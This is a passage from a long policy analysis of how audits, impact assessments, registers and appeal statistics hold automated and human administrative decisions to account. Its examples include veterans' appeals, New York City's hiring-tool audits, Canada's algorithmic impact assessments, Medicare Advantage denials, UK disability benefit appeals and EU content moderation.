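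The selection of appeals does not explain why the review had no effect, since veterans chose whether to appeal in both groups. A likelier reason is how the reviewers defined an error. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a later version of the programme and reported in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. A majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief had to agree on an error before they could write to the judge, who could ignore them. The court, which applied a different standard, sent back about 80% of the decisions it received over three years, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. A poor explanation may seldom be an undebatable error, so the reviewers could pass decisions that the court would reject.

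The Board also had a reason to keep this definition, because its accuracy rate was one of the performance measures that affected its funding and a stricter review would have lowered the rate. The general counsel of the Department of Veterans Affairs questioned the figures in 2010, and in 2017 about 100 staff attorneys told Congress that they had lost confidence in the Board's management. David Ames, a former head of the review office who became one of the study's authors, told Stanford News that the Board was wasting some of its best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

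The result weakens Mashaw's case for quality control but does not test all of it. Mashaw wanted agencies to trace errors to their causes, and there is little sign that the Board did. By 2023 it was reviewing about 300 drafts a month and issuing about 100,000 decisions a year, so even perfect reviews could have directly corrected fewer than 4% of them. Any larger benefit had to come from finding out why judges made mistakes. GAO found that the Board had not fully analysed the causes of its most common errors and did not examine whether its judges decided consistently. The Board had also lost some data, and GAO could not verify the accuracy rate for two of the four years it checked.

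Comparing reviewed cases with unreviewed ones would also fail to detect an improvement in both groups, which could happen if a letter about one case led a judge to decide every later case better. The court was still sending back most appealed decisions years later, so a large undetected improvement is unlikely.

The Board has since changed the programme. Under a procedure from December 2024, a second official certifies the calculation, and judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error. Board officials told GAO that most judges were accepting the corrections by July 2025. This is progress on one weakness, but reviewers and judges can still agree on a decision that the court disagrees with. As of March 2025, the Board had not fully carried out GAO's advice to investigate the causes of errors. It rejected GAO's advice to study consistency, arguing that judges should be independent.

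An agency that audits its own software faces the same temptation as the Board. Ho and Marcus argue in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that agencies should disclose enough about their quality reviews for judges and the public to verify that the reviews work. Random selection makes this fairly easy, because if an agency randomly chooses which automated decisions its staff will check, outsiders can later compare how the checked and unchecked decisions fare on appeal.

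### Inspectors who checked each other

Quality review worked better in a trial of food safety inspections in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The county randomly assigned half of its inspectors to peer review. According to an account from Stanford Law School, each spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly selected colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, and each scored the kitchen independently.

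Inspectors who saw the same kitchen disagreed about violations nearly 60% of the time. Peer review led them to cite more violations. According to Stanford Lawyer, the increase came mainly from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite any, so the group became more consistent.

Inspectors could in principle agree on the wrong score, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. But the trial avoided two of the Board's problems. Both inspectors had seen the kitchen themselves, and neither used a definition of error that protected the other's decision. The trial also affected how the inspectors worked in general, while the Board's attorneys mostly commented on one draft at a time.

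Software that applies fixed rules always gives the same answer for the same data, so it does not need peer review for consistency, though the people who audit it might. If two officials disagree on more than half the files they both read, an audit that treats one official's answers as correct will partly measure that official's habits. Before an agency uses people's decisions to grade the software, it should have several people decide the same sample independently and measure how often they agree.

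Outside expertise had a more modest effect in a trial at the US Patent and Trademark Office, described in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020). The researchers arranged expert peer review for some patent applications. The examiners of those applications searched the scientific literature more and were less likely to grant the patent at first. But the effects were much weaker than earlier writers had predicted, and the costs of helping examiners with each case were much higher.

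### Knowing that one will have to explain

Psychologists have studied accountability on a smaller scale in experiments, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their answers. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability does not reliably improve judgement. People think harder and more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves, and if they don't know what the audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how people reached their answer, not just the answer itself.

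When these conditions are missing, accountability can have no effect or make matters worse. People who know their audience's opinion tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves look for arguments in their own defence. People who expect to justify a prediction may, in trying to be conscientious, give weight to irrelevant details they would otherwise have ignored.

Many reviewers of automated decisions work under poor conditions by this standard. The software shows them an answer before they have formed their own, and they may know that their managers want the backlog cleared. An agency could improve both conditions by having reviewers record a view before seeing the software's result and by questioning them about their reasoning in a random sample of cases.

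In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants performed a simulated flying task with the help of a computer that was usually right. Sometimes it failed to report a problem that the instruments showed, and sometimes it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed less bad advice. The effect depended on what participants were accountable for, so agencies that judge their reviewers mainly on speed may not see the same benefit.

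Professional pilots responded differently in an earlier simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel that way. Perhaps professionals already feel responsible, so an experimenter's instructions add little. If so, a benefits office could not expect much from reminding its experienced staff that they are accountable.

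In both studies, people watched instruments that revealed the computer's mistake. Accountability can make a reviewer look at the evidence, but it can't supply evidence that the file does not contain, such as the land journeys missing from HMRC's flight records.

### Whom people blame

Accountability also depends on the forum, whose members may blame the wrong party. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical accidents in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

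A reviewer who approves a wrong refusal is like that driver, because both the software and the human have failed. The experiment therefore supports Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. However, it concerned fatal accidents, and a driver usually has more control over a car than a benefits officer has over a computer system.

If an organisation removes the human reviewer, people may not blame the organisation instead. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), ran eight studies about companies whose hiring decisions discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a human was, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers attribute this to people not seeing an algorithm as motivated by prejudice.

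An organisation that automates its decisions may thus escape some of the public anger that the same decisions by its staff would have caused. The effect may be smaller for a mistaken benefit cut, where few people would have suspected an official of prejudice. Participants in these studies read short descriptions, while a court or an audit office can demand documents and question witnesses. But an ombudsman relies on public and political pressure, which may be weaker when a computer made the error. This is a reason to make the organisation liable by law, so that its liability does not depend on public anger.

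### Which checks changed behaviour

The field experiments and the psychological studies point to similar conditions, even though they concern very different settings.

| Check | Who set the standard | What people risked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit in Java | A government agency outside the village | Public embarrassment and lost votes | Missing spending fell by about 8 points |
| Open meetings in Java | The villagers | Complaints, but seldom any action | Missing wages fell, but overall theft hardly changed |
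| Independent auditors in Gujarat | Engineers who repeated the measurements | Lower pay for auditors, penalties for factories | False reports fell by 80%, and pollution fell |
| Review of veterans' appeals | The Board itself | A letter that the judge could ignore | No appreciable effect |
| Peer review in King County | Colleagues who saw the same kitchen | Disagreement with a colleague | More violations cited, and more consistency |
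| Accountability in a flight simulator | The experimenters | Having to justify their performance | Students made fewer errors, but pilots did not |

The checks in Java and Gujarat changed what people did because they knew of the check beforehand, someone else judged the result, and a bad result would have consequences for them. The review of veterans' appeals lacked the last two conditions. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for a single conversation are much the same. The King County results suggest that a penalty is not always necessary, at least among professionals who want to do the job properly and learn that a colleague would have done it differently.

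In Java and Gujarat, an institution provided the check, but the consequences fell on particular people, such as a village head who wanted to be re-elected or an auditor who wanted the higher fee. An agency that replaces its reviewers with audits would need someone in a similar position, such as a senior official whose job depends on what the auditors find, and HMRC's child benefit scheme had no such official.

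None of these experiments replaced reviewers with audits. The audits in Java and Gujarat also supplemented weak supervision, so they show what a good audit adds to a poor system, not what a system would lose by keeping the audit and removing a competent reviewer.

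## Whether required audits, assessments and registers are carried out

Researchers made sure that the audits in Java and Gujarat took place, but a legislature that orders audits of software has to rely on companies and agencies to carry them out, and on someone to notice if they don't. Researchers studying rules already in force can check whether an organisation complied, whether anyone outside learned from it, and whether any decision changed. Most of their findings concern the paperwork, because they can look for a document on a website but seldom see the decisions behind it.

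### The audit that New York City requires

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

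The auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of people the tool moves forward, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45, and the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method may discriminate. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, though it may also have given evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under other discrimination laws.

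In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that the audits were inadequate tests of bias. One reason is missing data. If a tool advances 45 of 100 women and half of the men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.9. But another 50 applicants might have left the question about sex blank, and the tool might have advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 55 of 150 women, a rate of 0.37, and the ratio falls to 0.73.

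Another reason is that the required numbers may not reflect how employers use the tools. When a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But an employer may interview only the 20 highest scorers, and if those are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

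The rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, so employers and their auditors usually cannot inspect the training data. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did.

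### What a missing audit means

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. They confirmed audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues do not call this mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their use. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, might still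 be looking for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and not published it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether the absence of an audit is lawful. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The 18 audits do not give a compliance rate, because no one outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 30 did, 60% of them complied, but if 300 did, only 6% complied.

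The published audits probably also show better results than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them fell below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold poor results, because the largest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they could not establish why.

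Employers may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, because a ratio based on five people means very little. But it removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups, so the audit gives the least protection to the smallest groups in an employer's data.

Job seekers learned little from what employers did publish. The students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding anything, and none of the 13 distinct audit reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. They noticed that some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so readers could not tell whether a tool had become fairer unless they had saved the earlier audit.

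### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department identified one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Both used the same published material, so the department lacked care or expertise more than access. Its reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

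The complaint system was no better, as 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from a software vendor, reports only two real complaints in two years. Better call handling would have a limited effect on that number, because rejected applicants can rarely tell whether software ranked them, let alone whether the employer should have had it audited. The law also gives applicants no right to sue over a missing audit. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools.

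Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding AI hiring tools even though no one was enforcing the city's law on them. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. It is unknown whether this made hiring fairer, because employers do not have to publish the selection rates of the recruiters who replaced the software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and the city may learn more from it.

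### Canada's questionnaire

Since 2019, Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, its main safeguard, before first using a system that makes or supports decisions about people. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes the assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it. Each answer earns points, and the total places the system at one of four levels.

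| Level | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and easily reversed | The system |
| II | Moderate, and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, and irreversible | A person |

Other duties increase with the level. At level II a department must obtain a peer review, record its consultations, test for basic forms of bias, review the system every quarter, allow staff to override it and give people a way to challenge the outcome. A level IV system also needs the approval of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

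The Directive therefore accepts institutional safeguards alone for moderate decisions but requires a person to make serious ones. The department that wants the system answers the questions that set the system's level, including whether it falls at level II, where no person has to decide, or level III, where one must. The department can also lower the system's risk score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk. A system with 55% of the possible risk points would then drop from level III to level II. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but a department earns the points by reporting that it has them.

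### The visa system on paper and from outside

The immigration department used the questionnaire for a system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which cover visits such as holidays and family stays. The system uses decision trees, which put each application through a sequence of simple tests. It assigns applications to tiers by complexity and can find a straightforward applicant eligible without an officer. Only officers can refuse an application, and an officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible to Canada. Officers do not see the system's rules or analysis, which should protect them from automation bias.

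The department rated the system at level II and described its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the model and called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". It endorsed retraining the model every three months and suggested experimenting with more complex methods, such as neural networks. The department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain.

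The department completed the assessment, obtained the review and published both. But only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, and many of the supporting documents, such as the records of bias testing, are not public. Readers learn that the department tested for bias but cannot check the tests. The assessment also gives little detail about what puts an application in one tier rather than another.

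Das and colleagues then looked at how well applicants could understand the process. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, of which about 5% clearly concerned temporary visas. One person asked about a friend who had wanted to change planes in Canada during a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stop but was refused for insufficient finances. Others asked whether their nationality or an American visa would affect their chances. Several tried to work out how long they would wait, as the official estimate rose from about 210 days to more than 390.

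The official account of the system's impact includes little about waiting. One woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November. They had already been refused once, and she was afraid that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. A department can truthfully call the effect of a refusal reversible because it can overturn the decision, but a visa that arrives in January is too late for the birth. Das and colleagues also argue that the system's benefits are uneven, because it speeds up applications that were already simple while complicated ones are still delayed.

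The study does not show that the software caused these problems. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and those with unexplained refusals have more reason to post. The researchers also did not measure how the sorting affected anyone's waiting time. Officers made the refusals, so the findings are also evidence that human decision-makers do not always give useful explanations. Some of the vagueness may come from Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that the department has also used since 2018. It condenses files so that officers can decide faster, and lawyers have complained that the resulting refusals read like templates.

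### How organisations hollow out an assessment

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst gave a general explanation of why assessments disappoint. He argues that they should make developers consider possible harms while the design can still change, and should leave a record from which regulators can learn. Because regulators know less about the systems than developers do, they have to let developers decide which harms to consider and how to measure them. Inside the organisation, those choices pass to managers and lawyers who want to limit liability and finish on time. They may treat the duty as a form to complete, even if the people who fill it in are sincere.

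HMRC's equality assessment for its child benefit scheme fits this account well, since completing it did not stop staff from later dropping the payroll check. The Canadian visa system fits less well, because the department turned down more complex, possibly more accurate models so that it could explain its results. An assessment should encourage this kind of choice, but the published documents do not show whether this one caused it or only recorded it. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the design before and after the assessment or interview the people who built the system, rather than just count published forms.

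Selbst argues that even assessments that fail to change a design can build expertise and leave records that help regulators write better rules. Wright and colleagues cite him in making a similar case for New York City's law, which they think is most useful when it forces employers to measure their results and consider whether they need the tools at all.

### Registers of systems in use

Registers require less of an organisation than audits or assessments, since it only has to list and describe its systems. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. About 86% of the systems were for staff, and many of them summarise, search or translate documents. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system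 used.

Das, Tessono and colleagues describe the register as offering "visibility without contestability". Its entries usually describe what a system does and how much time it should save, but seldom mention how often it is wrong, how staff learn to use it or what an official may do with the result. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for instance, helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. A traveller who reads its entry can't tell whether an officer has to act on a flag or may ignore it. The immigration department's Chinook does not appear under that name, and the department has long maintained that it is not AI.

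Registers aren't designed to handle complaints, so this criticism may seem unfair. A lawyer or journalist who knows that a system exists can request documents about it, and the researchers could discuss Fuzzy Search only because the government had listed it. But the register would help more if each entry linked to the system's impact assessment and to instructions for challenging its results. Few entries mention a completed assessment. Das, Tessono and colleagues cite another count, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools in Canada had published government assessments. Some of those tools may not have needed one, so this figure has the same weakness as the count of hiring audits.

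The American federal inventory is much larger, with 3,611 entries. The 445 that agencies class as high-impact must follow the minimum practices of memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor its performance and train the staff who operate it. They must also provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal and seek comments from users and the public. An agency that had not done this within a year was supposed to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

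The inventory's count of 445 systems does not show how many of them meet these requirements. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, cite a review that searched public records for evidence that agencies had carried out 45 earlier federal requirements on AI, and could verify fewer than 40% of them. The agencies may have met some of the others without publishing anything, but a court or a citizen could not have known. Caputo proposes that judges defer to agencies that audit their AI, but judges would first have to establish that the agencies had done the audits.

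Agencies also decide which of their systems to list. Since 2024 the British government has required its departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had been published by that January. In New York, a 2026 state audit examined the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed more tools than any before it. An auditor cannot tell from the number of entries how many tools are missing, and needs a source that the agency did not write for the register, such as its payments to software companies.

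### Who can invoke each instrument

Gaikwad and colleagues suggest judging a rule by what it lets an affected person do. They ask who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the result. They also distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right a person can use against it.

North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework requires agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency doesn't notify a benefit claimant, it has broken the rules, but the claimant can't use the framework to make it comply.

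| Instrument | What the organisation must do | What an affected person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Audit the tool, publish a summary and notify candidates | Complain to the city, or ask for another selection process, which the employer can usually refuse |
| Canada's Directive | Assess the system and meet the duties for its level | Challenge the decision through the department's process |
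| Canada's AI register | List and describe systems | Read it |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Follow the minimum practices for high-impact systems | Appeal through the agency |
| North Carolina's framework | List systems, monitor them and give notice | Nothing, if the agency gives no notice |

The 2024 version of the American memorandum also required agencies to tell people about the use of AI and to let them opt out. The 2025 version dropped both requirements but kept the inventory of AI systems. Gaikwad and colleagues observe that a government's list of its own systems tends to last, while protections that exist only in an executive document can disappear with the next administration.

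The researchers interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI and read 49 policy documents from 19 states. Their explanation for what they found is partly practical. A governor can order agencies to make an inventory, and existing offices can compile it. An enforceable right needs the legislature, and a complaints office needs staff and money. "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates," one member told them. They also warn that an inventory could make legislators think the problem is solved before anyone can challenge a decision, though they present this as a risk to test and do not claim to have observed it. North Carolina's timetable offers a test, with a channel for public feedback due by December 2026 and disclosure of AI in decisions about benefits due by March 2027.

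A duty can still protect people who have no right to enforce it if someone else enforces it. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers notice, correction and human review but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Individuals don't have to pay for a lawsuit, but their protection then depends heavily on the enforcer, as New York City's experience shows.

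People can also rely on rules that aren't specific to AI. Someone refused public assistance in North Carolina can already appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court, and can inspect the case file during the appeal. But a claimant who doesn't know that software influenced the refusal has little reason to ask about its role.

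## What appeal statistics show

Organisations that publish little else about their decisions often publish how many people appealed and how many won. The people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so even if most appeals succeed, that does not show that most of the decisions were wrong.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 10% of them, and 80% of those 10,000 appeals succeed. If every appeal was decided correctly, 8,000 of the appealed denials were wrong and 2,000 were right, but nobody has re-examined the other 90,000.

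| Share of the 90,000 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 8% |
| 10% | 17,000 | 17% |
| 50% | 53,000 | 53% |
| All | 98,000 | 98% |

The true error rate could therefore be anything from 8% to 98%. If people with good cases are more likely to appeal, then at most 80% of the unappealed denials were wrong, and the overall error rate is between 8% and 80%. But that assumption fails if the people who don't appeal are the sickest, or the least able to fill in a form.

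Even the lower limit of 8% is less certain than it looks. Appeal bodies make mistakes too, and some appeals succeed because the patient sends in a document that the first decision-maker never had. In those cases, the denial was wrong about the patient but reasonable given the file. An insurer that hears its own appeals could also lower the success rate of appeals by rejecting more of them.

### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

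Medicare is the American public health insurance scheme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. About 33 million of them belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. For many expensive services, the insurers require approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Only 11.5% of the refusals led to an appeal, up from 7.5% in 2019. The insurers hear these appeals themselves, and they at least partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of cases.

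Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093). By the same reasoning as in the invented example, the share of refusals that were wrong is between 9% and 98%. KFF, a health policy research organisation, adds that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents.

Federal inspectors got a better estimate of the error rate by sampling refusals whether or not anyone had appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. According to a legal summary co-written by Pandya, three cases proved ineligible, coding experts reviewed the other 247, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The inspectors concluded that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's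 coverage rules, though with a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 18%. Some errors were systematic because insurers had added their own requirements, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan.

Appeals can succeed 80% of the time even if only 13% of refusals are wrong, since patients and doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case or a missing document to send. In 2019 appeals reversed about 6% of refusals. As a rough estimate, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrongful refusals, even if all the reversed refusals were among the 13%.

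AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the inspectors' report misleading. It argued that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018 and that the inspectors objected to just 33 refusals (ThinkAdvisor, *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials*, 2022). If insurers refuse 5% of requests and 13% of those refusals are wrong, wrongful refusals make up only 0.65% of all requests. But if the 13% rate still held in 2024, there would have been more than 500,000 wrongful refusals that year.

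Appeal and reversal rates differ widely between insurers. In 2024, people appealed 19.9% of CVS Health's refusals and 1.6% of Kaiser's. Centene reversed 95.5% of its appealed refusals, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may have made more bad decisions, or it may refuse incomplete requests quickly and approve them once the paperwork arrives. The federal data do not show which explanation is right, because insurers report only totals for each contract. A pilot scheme is now collecting figures by plan and type of service.

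The totals also don't distinguish refusals by software from refusals by people. KFF notes that some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data don't show how many of the 4.1 million refusals involved it, so the success rate is not evidence for or against automation. More recent figures have the same limitation. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026) reports KFF's finding that insurers refused 12% to 18% of standard requests in 2025 across three kinds of cover. Those percentages leave out urgent requests, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 7.7%.

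An audit could supply information that the appeal data lack. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests in 2024, a larger share than any other large insurer, and reviewed its medical policies in 2026. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the audit found minor problems in how the company develops its policies but did not examine how it applies them. Having outside physicians check a few hundred randomly chosen refusals would have been more informative.

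### A disability benefit that people decide

Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability, has a clear decision-maker in each case, a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The case manager decides after a health professional has assessed the claimant and recommended a score for everyday tasks such as preparing food. Claimants who disagree must first ask DWP to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

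DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks 3.6 million initial decisions from January 2021 to December 2025 through reconsideration and appeal. Claimants asked DWP to reconsider 20% of them, and DWP changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed. Claimants appealed against 7% of the initial decisions. DWP changed the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19% of those appeals, and tribunals overturned the decision in 65% of the appeals they heard.

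Tribunals overturned only 3% of all initial decisions. Both this figure and the 65% are correct, but neither is the error rate. The 3% has a denominator that includes many people who received what they wanted, and it leaves out cases in which DWP changed its decision before a hearing. DWP did so in roughly 110,000 reconsiderations and 50,000 appeals. Together with the 110,000 or so decisions that tribunals overturned, this means that about 7% of initial decisions were changed in claimants' favour, or slightly less if some claimants won at two stages.

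Human decision-makers can lose about two-thirds of appeal hearings, so an equally high loss rate for an automated system would not by itself show that automation was the problem.

The gap between 16% and 65% suggests that it matters who hears the challenge. Part of the gap must come from selection, because the tribunal sees only people who persisted after DWP turned them down. Claimants may also bring new evidence to the tribunal. But an office that reconsiders its own decisions uses the same guidance and may repeat the same mistake.

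### Who does not appeal

Only 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. Even if everyone who appealed had got nothing from the reconsideration, about 60% of the people in that position did not appeal. For DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), researchers interviewed 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not asked for a reconsideration. Some of the 20 were content with their award or had never expected one. Others were worn out by the application, thought a challenge was pointless, or could not remember the letter explaining how to make one. "If you challenge something, it's a fight," said a claimant who had scored no points.

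Claimants could ask for a reconsideration only by telephone or post. One spent about an hour and 45 minutes trying to get through by phone. Another went in to work while sick to print the form. People with anxiety found it stressful to discuss their condition by phone. Some claimants whose first language was not English relied on relatives or translation apps to understand the letter.

Interviews with 37 people cannot show how common these problems are, and the researchers did not check whether the people who gave up would have won. But exhaustion and fear of the telephone have little to do with the strength of a claim. For a disability benefit, they may be more common among people with strong claims, since psychiatric disorders are the main condition in 39% of current PIP awards. This undermines the assumption that people with good cases will pursue them.

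Waiting also discourages people. Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years* cites tribunal figures of an average 33-week wait and 53,000 outstanding PIP appeals, up from 14,000 in 2021. Claimants who win receive arrears, but they can't use that money to pay rent while they wait.

### Appeals designed for mass decisions

Social media companies decide far more cases than any benefits agency, and software makes many of the decisions. TikTok told EU regulators that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the content that broke its rules before any person had looked at it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The company said that 97.6% of these automated decisions later proved accurate. It reported 112 million removals. If 93.8% of them, or about 105 million, were automated, a 2.4% error rate would mean about 2.5 million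 mistakes. The reliability of the 97.6% figure depends on whether TikTok tested a random sample or counted every removal as accurate unless someone successfully appealed it.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, combines several of the institutional instruments for such decisions. After a platform sends a user its statement of reasons for restricting a post, the user can complain to the platform. Under Article 20, quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the decision was unfounded. It must give reasons for its answer and reach that answer under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

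A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. Thomas Hughes, who runs one of these bodies, explains that they must be independent and charge users little or nothing (Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). The platform pays for the procedure and must engage in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision. Users can still go to court.

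The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, whether or not anyone complains. The platforms hire and pay the auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before an audit experiment there.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Courts could not have handled nearly that many challenges. But users chose which decisions to challenge, so the 30% may not reflect the error rate across all decisions. Reversal rates also differ between platforms. Automattic granted 42% of user appeals in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates.

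Out-of-court bodies see a tiny fraction of these disputes. *Transparency Report*, from Appeals Centre Europe, the Dublin body that Hughes runs, covers the year to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and decided more than 10,200:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
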